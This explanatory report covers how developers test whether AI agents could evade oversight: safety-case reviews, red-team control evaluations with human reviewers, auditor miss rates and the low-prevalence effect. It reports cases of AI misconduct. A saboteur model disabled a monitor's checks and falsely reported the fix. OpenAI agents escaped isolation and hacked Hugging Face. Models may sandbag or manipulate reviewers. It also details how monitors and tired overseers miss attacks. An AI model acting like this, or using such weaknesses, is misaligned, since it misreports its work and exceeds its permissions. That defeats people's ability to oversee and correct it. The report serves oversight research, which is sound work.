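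Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which every claim must rest on stated evidence and reviewers look for doubts that could overturn it. They first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing each other. They then analysed its scope, built their own model of the system, and worked out four ways the AI model could cause severe harm. Finally, they weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

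To weigh a piece of evidence *E* for a claim *C*, they asked how much more likely *E* would be if *C* were true than if it were false. The ratio

P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

expresses this. A ratio far above 1 means strong support, and a ratio of 1 means none. Barrett and colleagues gave verdicts in words, on a five-step scale, because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

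They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show expert-level stealth on the tasks that Google DeepMind designed. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. Their verdicts on situational awareness followed the same pattern. A model without stealth would probably fail the tasks, so failure supports the narrow claim. But a model might also fail them and do better in deployment, where it may have more tools and a longer memory. The probability of failing the tasks therefore depends less on whether the deployment claim is true.

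These verdicts are judgements rather than measurements, and the two team members who weighed the evidence thought the outputs of the exercise were not directly useful, though they valued it for making them examine the evidence from several angles. The specific objections in the counter-cases carry more weight. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best, that the awareness tasks were narrow, and that the stealth tasks were less independent of each other than their number suggests. Like Feakins and colleagues, they also object to relying only on tests of a finished model.

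Barrett and colleagues object most sharply to the premise that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled at hiding what they do. The claim that a model needs expert-level stealth rests on this premise. Phuong and colleagues cite "threat modelling and examples" for it, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short comparison between AI systems and employees.

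They offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth. One accepted change was enough in each case because it went through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed.

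The CrowdStrike case is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues use as a financial threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show how often a saboteur would get past the same controls. But those controls let through harmful changes that nobody had tried to hide, so a saboteur probably wouldn't need to be an expert at hiding one.

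The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. AI agents work faster than people and produce more than people can review, and many copies of a model can fail in the same way at once. Human overseers trust automated systems too readily, tire of alarms and work under time pressure, and the model's own output may manipulate them. The safety case does not specify how the oversight would work, so nobody can check whether it would handle these problems.

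Barrett and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with an unusually explicit argument and consider the gaps typical of the field. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or meant it as research.

### Does the criticism apply to manipulation scores?

The review did not examine manipulation scores, but most of its reasoning applies to them. A low score also comes from tasks the developer chose, and the company would use it to support a broader claim about deployment. It would be moderate evidence that the agent does not readily persuade crowdworkers about invented funds, but weak evidence that it could not persuade the company's reviewers. Barrett and colleagues also worry that developers are working to improve some of the abilities the safety case assumes are absent, because those abilities make products more useful. The same concern applies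 to persuasion, since a model that explains things clearly and understands what people want is a better assistant and potentially a better manipulator.

In one respect, manipulation scores are stronger evidence than the stealth challenges, which are a handful of simulated tasks. The best of the scores come from thousands of real people, so they directly measure human reactions and the statistical uncertainty.

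Manipulation scores are weaker evidence than the stealth challenges in two other respects. First, the stealth challenges at least give the model something to hide and a system that checks on it, while a chat about food supplements involves no oversight. Second, Phuong and colleagues argue that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. If they were right, showing that a model lacked either one would rule out every route to severe harm. No similar argument works for persuasion, because an agent can send data through an unmonitored connection without communicating with anyone.

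### Why a high score is more informative than a low one

A model can get a high score in a well-run test only by influencing people, but a low score can have many causes. The model may lack the skill or may have deliberately underperformed, or the testers may have used a poor prompt, chosen an unsuitable topic, or recruited too few people.

A high manipulation score can be stronger evidence than a low one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent can manipulate its reviewers. An agent that can do so scores high in only 60% of tests, because elicitation sometimes fails, and an agent that cannot scores high in 5%. After a high score, the probability that the agent can manipulate the reviewers is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. After a low score, it is still 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or 30%.

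Now suppose that a capable agent often recognises the test and holds back, so that it scores high only 20% of the time. After a low score, the probability that the agent can manipulate the reviewers is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or 46%, barely below the 50% that the company started with.

A high score shows that *m* may be large, but it doesn't refute the security claim. The procedure may be built so that *m* hardly matters, as with reviewers who see only code. However, the company can no longer defend the claim by arguing that the agent is unpersuasive, so it needs evidence about the procedure.

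### What scores are good for

Manipulation scores can still be useful. They take fewer resources to produce than a test of a whole procedure, and some need no human participants. A control evaluation requires a working oversight procedure, people to operate it and a red team to attack it.

Scores are also available earlier. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, before any customer had built an oversight procedure around the model. A developer that sees a sharp rise at that stage can still change the training. One score can also inform many deployments. A developer with thousands of business customers cannot send a red team to each one, but it can publish its results and describe the test conditions. Such results are a rough guide for customers, because the rankings in Zaman and colleagues' environments agreed poorly with each other.

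For the company with the coding agent, a score is most useful as a warning that its reviewers need more protection. If a new version of the model scores much higher than the old one, the company can replace the agent's free-text explanations with a fixed form, require a second approval for changes to the monitor, or move reviewers between projects so that none works with the agent for months at a time. These precautions add little burden, so a score can justify them even if it is far too weak to support a claim of "below 1%".

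Manipulation scores matter most for people who aren't protected by a company's oversight procedure. When someone at home asks a chatbot about a vaccine or a pension, no monitor or second approver checks the answer, and no auditor reads the conversation later. A red team has no procedure to test, so the best available evidence about that person's risk is how often the model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds.

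## How a control evaluation with human overseers is run

The company with the coding agent has an oversight procedure, so a red team can attack it. Korbak and colleagues divide a control evaluation into five phases: specify the safeguards, build a test environment, build a substitute for the model, run the attacks, and extrapolate from the results to the deployment. Each phase is harder when people take part, because reviewers get tired, they learn from one attack to the next, and an employer isn't as free to deceive them as it is to give software false information.

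### The claim, the procedure and the stand-in

Because the company's claim covers only undetected transfers, the red team loses if an auditor finds a transfer the next day. The company should write this rule down before the first attack, or it will be tempted to reclassify awkward results.

The team running the evaluation then sets the procedure in advance: the version of the monitor, the level of suspicion at which it flags an action, the number of reviewers on each shift, the share of unflagged actions that auditors read, and who may suspend the agent. If someone changes the monitor's settings halfway through, the two halves of the evaluation test different procedures.

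A rulebook is a poor description of the human part of the procedure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They write that effective oversight also requires time and clear responsibilities, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. For the coding agent, the testers need to find out whether a reviewer's "stop" button halts the agent or only opens a ticket for another team.

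The stand-in for harm has to be harmless if an attack succeeds, but it should require the same steps as real harm and look the same to the overseers. The planted file of invented customer records works if it sits behind the same permissions as the genuine records. If it sits in a folder called "test", the overseers have a clue they would not have in a real attack.

An attack can do real damage even when the data is invented. For example, if the red team persuades a reviewer to loosen the monitor, it is also looser for the agent's ordinary work. The company can avoid this by running the test in a copy of its systems, but the staff will probably notice. If the test runs in the live system, a controller who knows about every attack has to undo the effects of each attack and be able to end the test at any moment.

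### What the red team may do

The red team usually replaces the agent with a substitute. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a version of the model that the team has trained to try various kinds of manipulation when it has the opportunity. If the monitor is an AI model that the company doesn't trust either, the red team may also build a substitute for it, because a misaligned monitor could cooperate with the agent it is supposed to watch. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which the red team controls every untrusted model in the scenario.

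Suppose the company gives the red team four people, six weeks of preparation, enough computing power to train the substitute, and 60 attempts. Readers of the result need to know this budget, because surviving two days of half-hearted attacks is very weak evidence that a procedure is secure.

The company also has to decide how much to tell the red team. An agent that has worked there for months may have read the monitor's code and learned which reviewers ask questions. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore suggest giving the red team information about the safeguards, and perhaps non-public information about the people it will target. If the red team knows more than the agent could learn, a pass is strong evidence that the procedure is secure, but after a failure the company can't be sure that the real agent would have managed the same attack. A pass is only weak evidence if the red team knows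 less than the agent.

Whether the red team is allowed to revise its approach matters just as much. The real agent can see which of its actions reviewers question and then try something else. A red team that has to submit all 60 attacks in advance can't do this, so the test would measure how well the procedure works against an opponent that doesn't adapt.

The defenders may revise their approach too. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes a process with a blue team, a red team and a judge. The blue team argues that its safeguards would stop a hostile model, and the red team disputes this and proposes at least one way around them. If tests show that the safeguards are too weak, the blue team changes them and a new round begins. The red team can keep making proposals after deployment. Each round needs new attacks, because a company that has patched its procedure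 against 60 known attacks will stop those but may still miss a new one.

### Mixing in attacks and keeping score

In a hypothetical four-week test, the agent takes 280,000 actions, and the red team hides 60 attacks among them. The controllers keep a sealed list of the attacks. Reviewers and auditors do their usual jobs with their usual tools, and they can still ask a colleague, escalate or suspend the agent.

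Attacks are rare at one in every 4,700 actions, but still far more frequent than the company expects in normal operation. At one attack every three months, however, 60 attacks would take 15 years. The company therefore has to fit them into a shorter period and accept that a reviewer who caught an attack the day before may look harder than one who has never seen an attack.

Suppose the monitor flags 48 of the 60 attacks. Reviewers reject 44 of these and approve four. The four approved attacks and the 12 unflagged ones go through, and the auditors later find five of these 16.

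| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped before the stand-in harm | 44 of 60 | 73% |
| Attacks that succeeded but that auditors found later | 5 of 60 | 8% |
| Attacks that succeeded and that nobody found | 11 of 60 | 18% |
| Harmless actions that the monitor flagged | 2,800 of 279,940 | 1% |
| Flagged harmless actions that reviewers rejected | 140 of 2,800 | 5% |
| Tasks the agent finished, compared with a run without oversight | 460 of 500 | 92% |

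The relevant figure for the company's claim is 11 of 60, or 18%. If the claim were about prevention, the five attacks that the auditors found would also count, and the figure would be 27%. The procedure fails either way, because 18% is already far above the 1% limit, even if the agent attacked only once in three months.

The average may also understate the risk. Suppose the red team tried one approach ten times and went undetected seven times, while its other 50 attempts produced only four undetected transfers. A hostile agent that knew this would always use the successful approach, so the company should plan for a success rate of 70% rather than the average of 18%. But the 70% comes from only ten attempts at an approach the red team picked out after seeing the results, so the company should have the red team repeat that approach before settling on a number.

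The lower half of the table shows the drawbacks of the oversight. These matter because the company could stop every attack by rejecting every action, but the agent would then be useless. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. At three minutes each, the 2,848 flagged actions took about 142 hours to review over the four weeks, and an exhausted reviewer will miss more of the real attacks.

Dassanayake and colleagues recommend recording miss rates and false alarm rates separately for different types of manipulation, as well as the time until detection. Time matters because a small file can be sent out in seconds. If reviewers look at an action only after it has run, a fast alarm can reveal a transfer but can't prevent it.

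### Whether the overseers know, and who they are

When overseers know that a test is on this week, they read more carefully, so the result shows roughly the best they can do. An announced test is therefore useful for finding faults, because overseers who miss an attack they were looking for will probably also miss it when they haven't been warned. An announced test in which they catch everything is much weaker evidence, because the company's claim covers three months in which nobody will have warned them.

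An unannounced test measures ordinary vigilance, but a reviewer who believes that customer data is leaking may suspend a service, wake up an executive or call the police. Someone more senior therefore has to know enough to intervene. Even after the tests end, staff who have been through several may dismiss a real attack as another test. The company can reduce this risk by requiring everyone to treat every alarm as real until the controller says otherwise.

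The choice of overseers can distort the result in the same way as a warning. The company could spare its own staff by hiring outside programmers to play the reviewers, but outsiders don't know the code or the agent and have no months of good experience that might make them trust it. They also don't have the reviewers' workload, which in the example is about 100 flagged actions a day. A participant who spends 20 minutes on each action isn't testing a procedure the company could use, because a day's flags would take about 33 hours to review. The best test uses the company's own reviewers on their normal shifts, including the night shift and the week before a release, when managers are pressing them to approve the agent's changes.

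The staff also need their normal powers. If participants can only tick a box marked "suspicious", the test measures whether they become suspicious, but not whether they would have been willing to suspend the agent with a deadline two hours away, whether the person on call would have answered, or whether the suspension would have worked. A procedure can fail at any of these points even if its reviewers have excellent judgement.

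### Consent and debriefing

An unannounced test deceives employees, who think they are working with the usual agent while a red team tries to fool them, possibly using what the agent has learned about them over months. Dassanayake and colleagues say that tests with human participants must follow standard ethical guidelines. They say threats, bribery and blackmail may be impossible to test on people at all, and they would use another AI system as the target for those attacks. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because Gemini 3 Pro behaved quite differently towards simulated people than towards real ones in Google DeepMind's experiments.

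For attacks that a company can ethically try on its staff, the best compromise is probably to get their consent in advance without giving a date. The company tells its overseers that a red team will control the agent at some point in the next six months. It describes the kinds of approach the team may use, rules out others, such as anything that touches on an employee's private life, and lets people decline without giving a reason. The warning makes the attack less of a surprise, but this effect fades as the weeks go by. A more serious problem is that the people who decline may be the easiest to manipulate, in which case the test will make the procedure look more secure than it is.

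After the test, the company should tell each participant which messages came from the red team and what happened as a result. It should keep individual results out of performance reviews, partly because a reviewer who expects punishment for a missed attack will reject anything unusual in the next test, which raises the false alarm rate. Debriefed participants will also talk to their colleagues, so a company with 20 reviewers can run only a few tests before all of them know what the red team's work looks like.

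### A blind test of a human auditor

Anthropic has run a test of this kind on one of its own auditors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) examined whether the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model would detect one that was trying to sabotage the company. Such an audit is meant to determine whether a model is hostile, whereas a control evaluation assumes that it is. But the experiment still shows how a skilled person performs when some of the models under review are hostile.

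The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code and tools. They trained three saboteurs from it, using examples of a model instructed to sabotage Anthropic's work. For two of the saboteurs, the examples came from a model instructed to be subtle, and for the third, from a model instructed to do as much damage as possible. The two benign models were the starting version and a version with extra training on documents about how Claude should behave.

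An automated auditing agent then tested the models in many different situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor, Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

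The automated agent did worse alone. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only the saboteur that had learned to do maximum damage. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but these notes got lost when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report, and the benign models misbehaved often enough to hide the difference in the averages. Bowman found the evidence by opening the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had marked as merely bizarre. In one, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor had switched off the monitor's checks and reported the problem solved.

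For the company with the coding agent, this is a good argument for letting auditors read the most suspicious individual actions instead of a weekly average. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a hostile agent, because the saboteurs were not trained to hide from an audit, which is why Treutlein and colleagues call them overt. In one transcript, a saboteur acted properly by refusing to deploy another model without authorisation, and only its written reasoning revealed a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. A model that left such a goal out of its written reasoning, or that did slightly poor work that looked like honest error, would be much harder to catch.

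The benign models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases, which made the auditor's task harder. Treutlein and colleagues write that the automated agent would have found all three saboteurs on its own if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. But the saboteurs also did some damage in programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which left more evidence to find. Bowman also knew that he was taking part in a test, and he did not have to spot a saboteur in the middle of a release, with colleagues waiting for his signature.

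### Replaying a recorded incident

OpenAI has tested its monitoring more cheaply, by replaying the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its agents escaped from isolation during cybersecurity evaluations and also broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but no internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents until 19 July. The company had not been running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on those evaluations.

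OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring, and in October it tested the new system on the recorded activity. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also described a real incident from September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

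The September figures are better evidence about human oversight than the replay, because they include a person's response. The replay measures time only up to the alert, so nobody had to decide whether the alert was genuine, find the right agents among many and shut them down while they were still working.

Recorded agents also can't adapt. They acted in July, when those monitors weren't covering them, and every replay repeats the same steps. Real agents that noticed the new monitoring might slow down, split up the work or stop explaining themselves in writing. After an alert, they might react to the first attempt to contain them. OpenAI also expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay tests it on an attack that OpenAI already knew about. The replay shows that the new monitoring would have caught that attack, but it doesn't give a miss rate for other attacks. A company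 can repeat such a test after every update to check that the update hasn't broken anything.

An early alert helps only if someone reads it. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the company's post, adds that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for everything it monitors. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Other alerts page people during working hours, except that paging is off for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the working-hours rule covers evaluations like those in July, an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is 63 hours, twice the warning time in the replay. The peak of the July attack began on a Saturday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

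OpenAI does use opponents that can adapt, but to test its technical barriers. The company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its training environment, reach the internet or contact agents from which they should be isolated. The outside groups METR and Redwood Research have also attacked an earlier version of the monitoring.

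### Force-on-force inspections

People who guard nuclear power plants have faced tests like this for decades. US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate security at the plants at least once every three years, with exercises in which the guards defend against a mock attack force. The exercises must simulate the threat as fully as practicable, and the NRC has to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the result.

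Much of the design resembles a control evaluation. A "design-basis threat" sets out the characteristics, equipment and tactics of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand, which avoids disputes afterwards about whether they were too strong. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 describes how inspectors first walk through the site, study the defence plan and play out attacks on a model of the plant. With help from US special operations command members, they then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points. In the exercise, the attackers try to reach safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic gear replaces the weapons and explosives.

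A second force defends against the mock attack, while the plant's normal guards stay on duty and take no part in the exercise. An AI company that tests its live system should copy this arrangement, because a real attack could happen during the exercise. But the defenders then know an exercise is on, so it can't measure how alert they would be on an ordinary night.

The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) acknowledges other ways in which these exercises are artificial. Simulations and time-outs can distort how the guards perform, and some tactics are impractical to simulate fairly. A single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack, leaving most of the guards with little to do.

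In 2025, the NRC ran 33 exercises across 18 inspections and cancelled another three, two because of the weather and one because of a gap in government funding. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. "Marginal" means the guards prevented the worst outcome but didn't stop the attackers before they had simulated destroying some of the equipment. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, between zero and two a year.

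The NRC can also rate an exercise "indeterminate", though it didn't do so in 2025. This rating covers exercises that an anomaly has spoiled, such as when guards win with methods that are not part of the site's plan or their training. Control evaluations could use the same category. If a reviewer stops an attack because a friend on the red team gave her a hint, the result should not count for or against the procedure.

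After an exercise reveals a serious weakness, inspectors review it promptly, and the plant puts temporary measures in place if needed while it works on a permanent fix. The formal penalty has been mild, as all eight ineffective exercises led to "green" findings, which indicate very low security significance and require no further action from the regulator once the plant has corrected the fault. One reason to keep penalties mild is that a plant that expects ruin from a failed exercise has a strong incentive to dispute the rules. The NRC's staff reported that even the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over the planning of scenarios.

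The staff therefore proposed dropping the labels, no longer treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself, and letting plants help write the scenarios, subject to the NRC's approval. In April 2026, the Commission accepted the shift towards learning and the larger role for the plants, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). It refused the staff's request for two exercises per inspection and kept one. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to stop running exercises and instead observe one that each plant runs itself.

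The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* presents the wider changes as a way to preserve the goals of security inspection at about half the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* describes them as undoing nearly all the improvements made after the 2001 attacks. The NRC staff had warned that giving plants a larger role in designing their own tests might raise doubts about independence. A company that runs a control evaluation on its own coding agent has this problem from the start, because it employs the overseers, pays the red team and decides what counts as a pass.

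## How well human overseers find what is hidden

In the hypothetical four-week test, the company's reviewers approved four of the 48 attacks that the monitor flagged and rejected 140 of the 2,800 harmless actions in the same queue. Their miss rate (the share of harmful actions that an overseer passes) was 8%, and their false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that an overseer flags or rejects) was 5%. Prevalence (the share of reviewed items that are harmful) was 48 in 2,848, or 1.7%.

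Either error rate is useless without the other, because a reviewer who rejects everything misses nothing, and one who approves everything never raises a false alarm. Prevalence then determines how far anyone can trust a rejection. With a miss rate *m*, a false alarm rate *a* and a prevalence *p*, the share of rejected actions that really are harmful is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

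In the test this was 44 of 184, or 24%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers with the same error rates would be right about fewer than 2% of the actions they rejected.

### Programmers checking a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting each task, they had to pass automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

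The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two more, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the checks. In the other two, the code visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers have results. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so a company can't use a reviewer's confidence to find the approvals that need a second look. Time spent looked more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

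In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required checks, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, but in five of them they didn't realise what it meant, and in four they saw the defect and failed to repair it. A log showing that a reviewer ran a test is therefore weak evidence that the test could have found a defect.

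Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates varied more by task than by skill level, ranging from 8% to 75%, so an average over a handful of defects depends heavily on which ones the testers chose.

Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases come from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds for reviewers at work, a hostile agent that had made an obvious mistake would need to complete only one task honestly before its reviewer relaxed.

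These figures are a poor estimate of the miss rate at the company. The sample was small, the tasks were short, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. The defects also looked like accidents. Nobody had hidden them from a particular reviewer, and the agent wasn't trying to talk anyone out of looking. On the other hand, one task in three contained a silent defect, far more than a reviewer at work would see.

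### Auditors facing a saboteur

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors against a person trying to deceive them. An expert researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. One of 25 auditors carried out each audit, with 90 minutes of working time, the record of file changes and commands, two AI-written audits, and permission to run further experiments. The auditors knew that about half the projects were sabotaged.

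Over 104 audits, the auditors did little better than chance. When an audit of a sabotaged project was paired at random with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion score 59% of the time (margin of error 37% to 77%), where guessing would give 50%. If a suspicion score of 50% or more counts as a flag, the auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones, a miss rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 35%. If one project in a hundred were sabotaged and these rates held, only 1.6% of flags would be correct. The auditors fully identified what the saboteur had done in 17% of cases.

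The saboteur had also guessed how easy each attack would be to detect. No auditor, human or AI, found any of the planted flaws in the two attacks rated hardest to detect. Two attacks are weak evidence, but a real saboteur could choose only attacks of this kind.

This is a much worse result than the Anthropic auditor's, but the saboteurs in the Anthropic test had no training in hiding. The task here may also be harder than the one the company's reviewers face. The attacker was a single expert who already knew the honest result, and judging a whole research project is harder than judging whether one command sends a file to an outside server. The rates are more relevant to the company's auditors than to its reviewers, because auditors may have to decide whether weeks of plausible work contain deliberate harm.

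### When harmful items are rare

Both experiments contained far more harmful items than a reviewer would normally meet. This may make overseers look better than they are, because people tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the original laboratory study, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

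People who expect to find nothing give up the search sooner. They also demand more evidence before they report a target. A standard model from signal detection theory shows how much this second change can do. Suppose each action gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, and she rejects it if the impression is stronger than a threshold *t*. Impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless actions and on *d′* for harmful ones. Then

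false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*) and miss rate = Φ(*t* − *d′*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With *d′* = 2.76 and *t* = 1.28, the reviewer misses 7% of harmful actions and rejects 10% of harmless ones. If she raises her threshold to 2.23, she misses 30% and rejects 1.3%. Her ability to tell the two apart, *d′*, is the same as before. Her manager might even think she had improved, because false alarms are visible and misses usually aren't.

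*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by a standardised difference of 1.8, which is very large, while their ability to tell targets from distractors did not change significantly. The shift was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects, a sign that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished.

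The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they were right, and in some tasks the effect appeared only with this feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. This is mildly good news for the company, since its reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was correct. But they do learn about many of their false alarms, when a programmer complains that a harmless change is stuck, and this could raise their thresholds in the same way.

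The effect also occurs at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in the test. A company could copy this design by planting the same actions first in its ordinary queue and then in an announced test.

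*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) did not find the effect when ten radiologists looked for three kinds of abnormality in lung scans. Cancer appeared in 2% of the images, and the radiologists missed 1.5% of the cancers. They missed 4.3% of the cases of a harmless abnormality that appeared in 40% of the images. The researchers think that knowing which abnormalities are dangerous protected the radiologists from the effect. But the images were easy, and half of them contained something to report, so the radiologists never got used to finding nothing. Each radiologist saw only 40 cancers, so the 1.5% comes from about six misses across all ten.

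All of this research studied people searching images, so applying it to people who read an AI agent's logs is an inference. The change in threshold is plausible for any repeated yes-or-no judgement, but someone reviewing a log can run a test or look up an address instead of relying on an impression. People do miss a lot when they read. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, though this doesn't establish that rarity caused the misses.

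### The reviewers' queue

A monitor increases the share of harmful actions among those that human reviewers see, but harmful actions usually remain rare. Suppose one of the coding agent's 10,000 daily actions is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the reviewers get 0.9 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. The share of harmful actions has risen nearly 90-fold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, but more than 99% of the actions in the queue are still harmless.

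Leaving the auditors aside, and with *m* as the reviewers' miss rate, the earlier formula for an attack's chance of getting through becomes

0.10 + 0.90*m*.

The result is 16% if reviewers miss 7% of the attacks they see, and 37% if they miss 30%. These two miss rates come from the original laboratory study and only illustrate how large the difference could be. A company that measured its reviewers in a test full of attacks might report 16% when the actual figure in deployment was 37%, even with the same model, monitor and staff.

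One harmful action a day is also far more than the company expects. If the agent attacks once in three months, the reviewers read about 9,000 flags in that time, and on average 0.9 of them (0.01%) is a real attack. Most laboratory studies of rare targets used a prevalence of 2–5%, and hardly any tested one as low as 0.01%. The hypothetical four-week test, in which 1.7% of flags were harmful, was more realistic than a test in which half the flags are attacks, but its prevalence was still about 170 times too high.

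Both 16% and 37% are far above the company's 1% limit. Auditors could bring the rate down to the limit by finding attacks afterwards, but if the agent attacks once, they would need a 94% chance of finding an attack that got through in the better case and 97% in the worse. They cannot achieve that by reading only a small sample of the agent's actions. Better reviewers alone wouldn't be enough either, because the monitor lets 10% of attacks past. The company has to improve the monitor and the auditing as well, or restrict the agent's permissions so that fewer actions can do harm.

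### Automation bias and fatigue

The calculation treats the monitor's errors and the reviewers' errors as separate, but reviewers see the monitor's output and may be swayed by automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. It also describes an experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people criminal case files with and without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because people stayed close to the score.

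A reviewer at the company may likewise trust a low suspicion score, or the agent's own description of what its code does. The description is more dangerous, because the agent that writes it may be hostile. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. The company could therefore ask for the reviewer's verdict before showing the score and the description, although this would take longer.

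A person with AI help can do worse than the better of the two alone. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, auditors with AI help scored 21.9% on identifying the planted flaws, with a partly correct diagnosis counted as half. Working alone and without permission to run experiments, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 32.6%. The auditors were limited to AI models released by June 2026, before either of these came out, so the comparison is imperfect. The margins of error for the differences also narrowly include zero. Still, the company should not assume that adding a human reviewer to an AI check always improves it.

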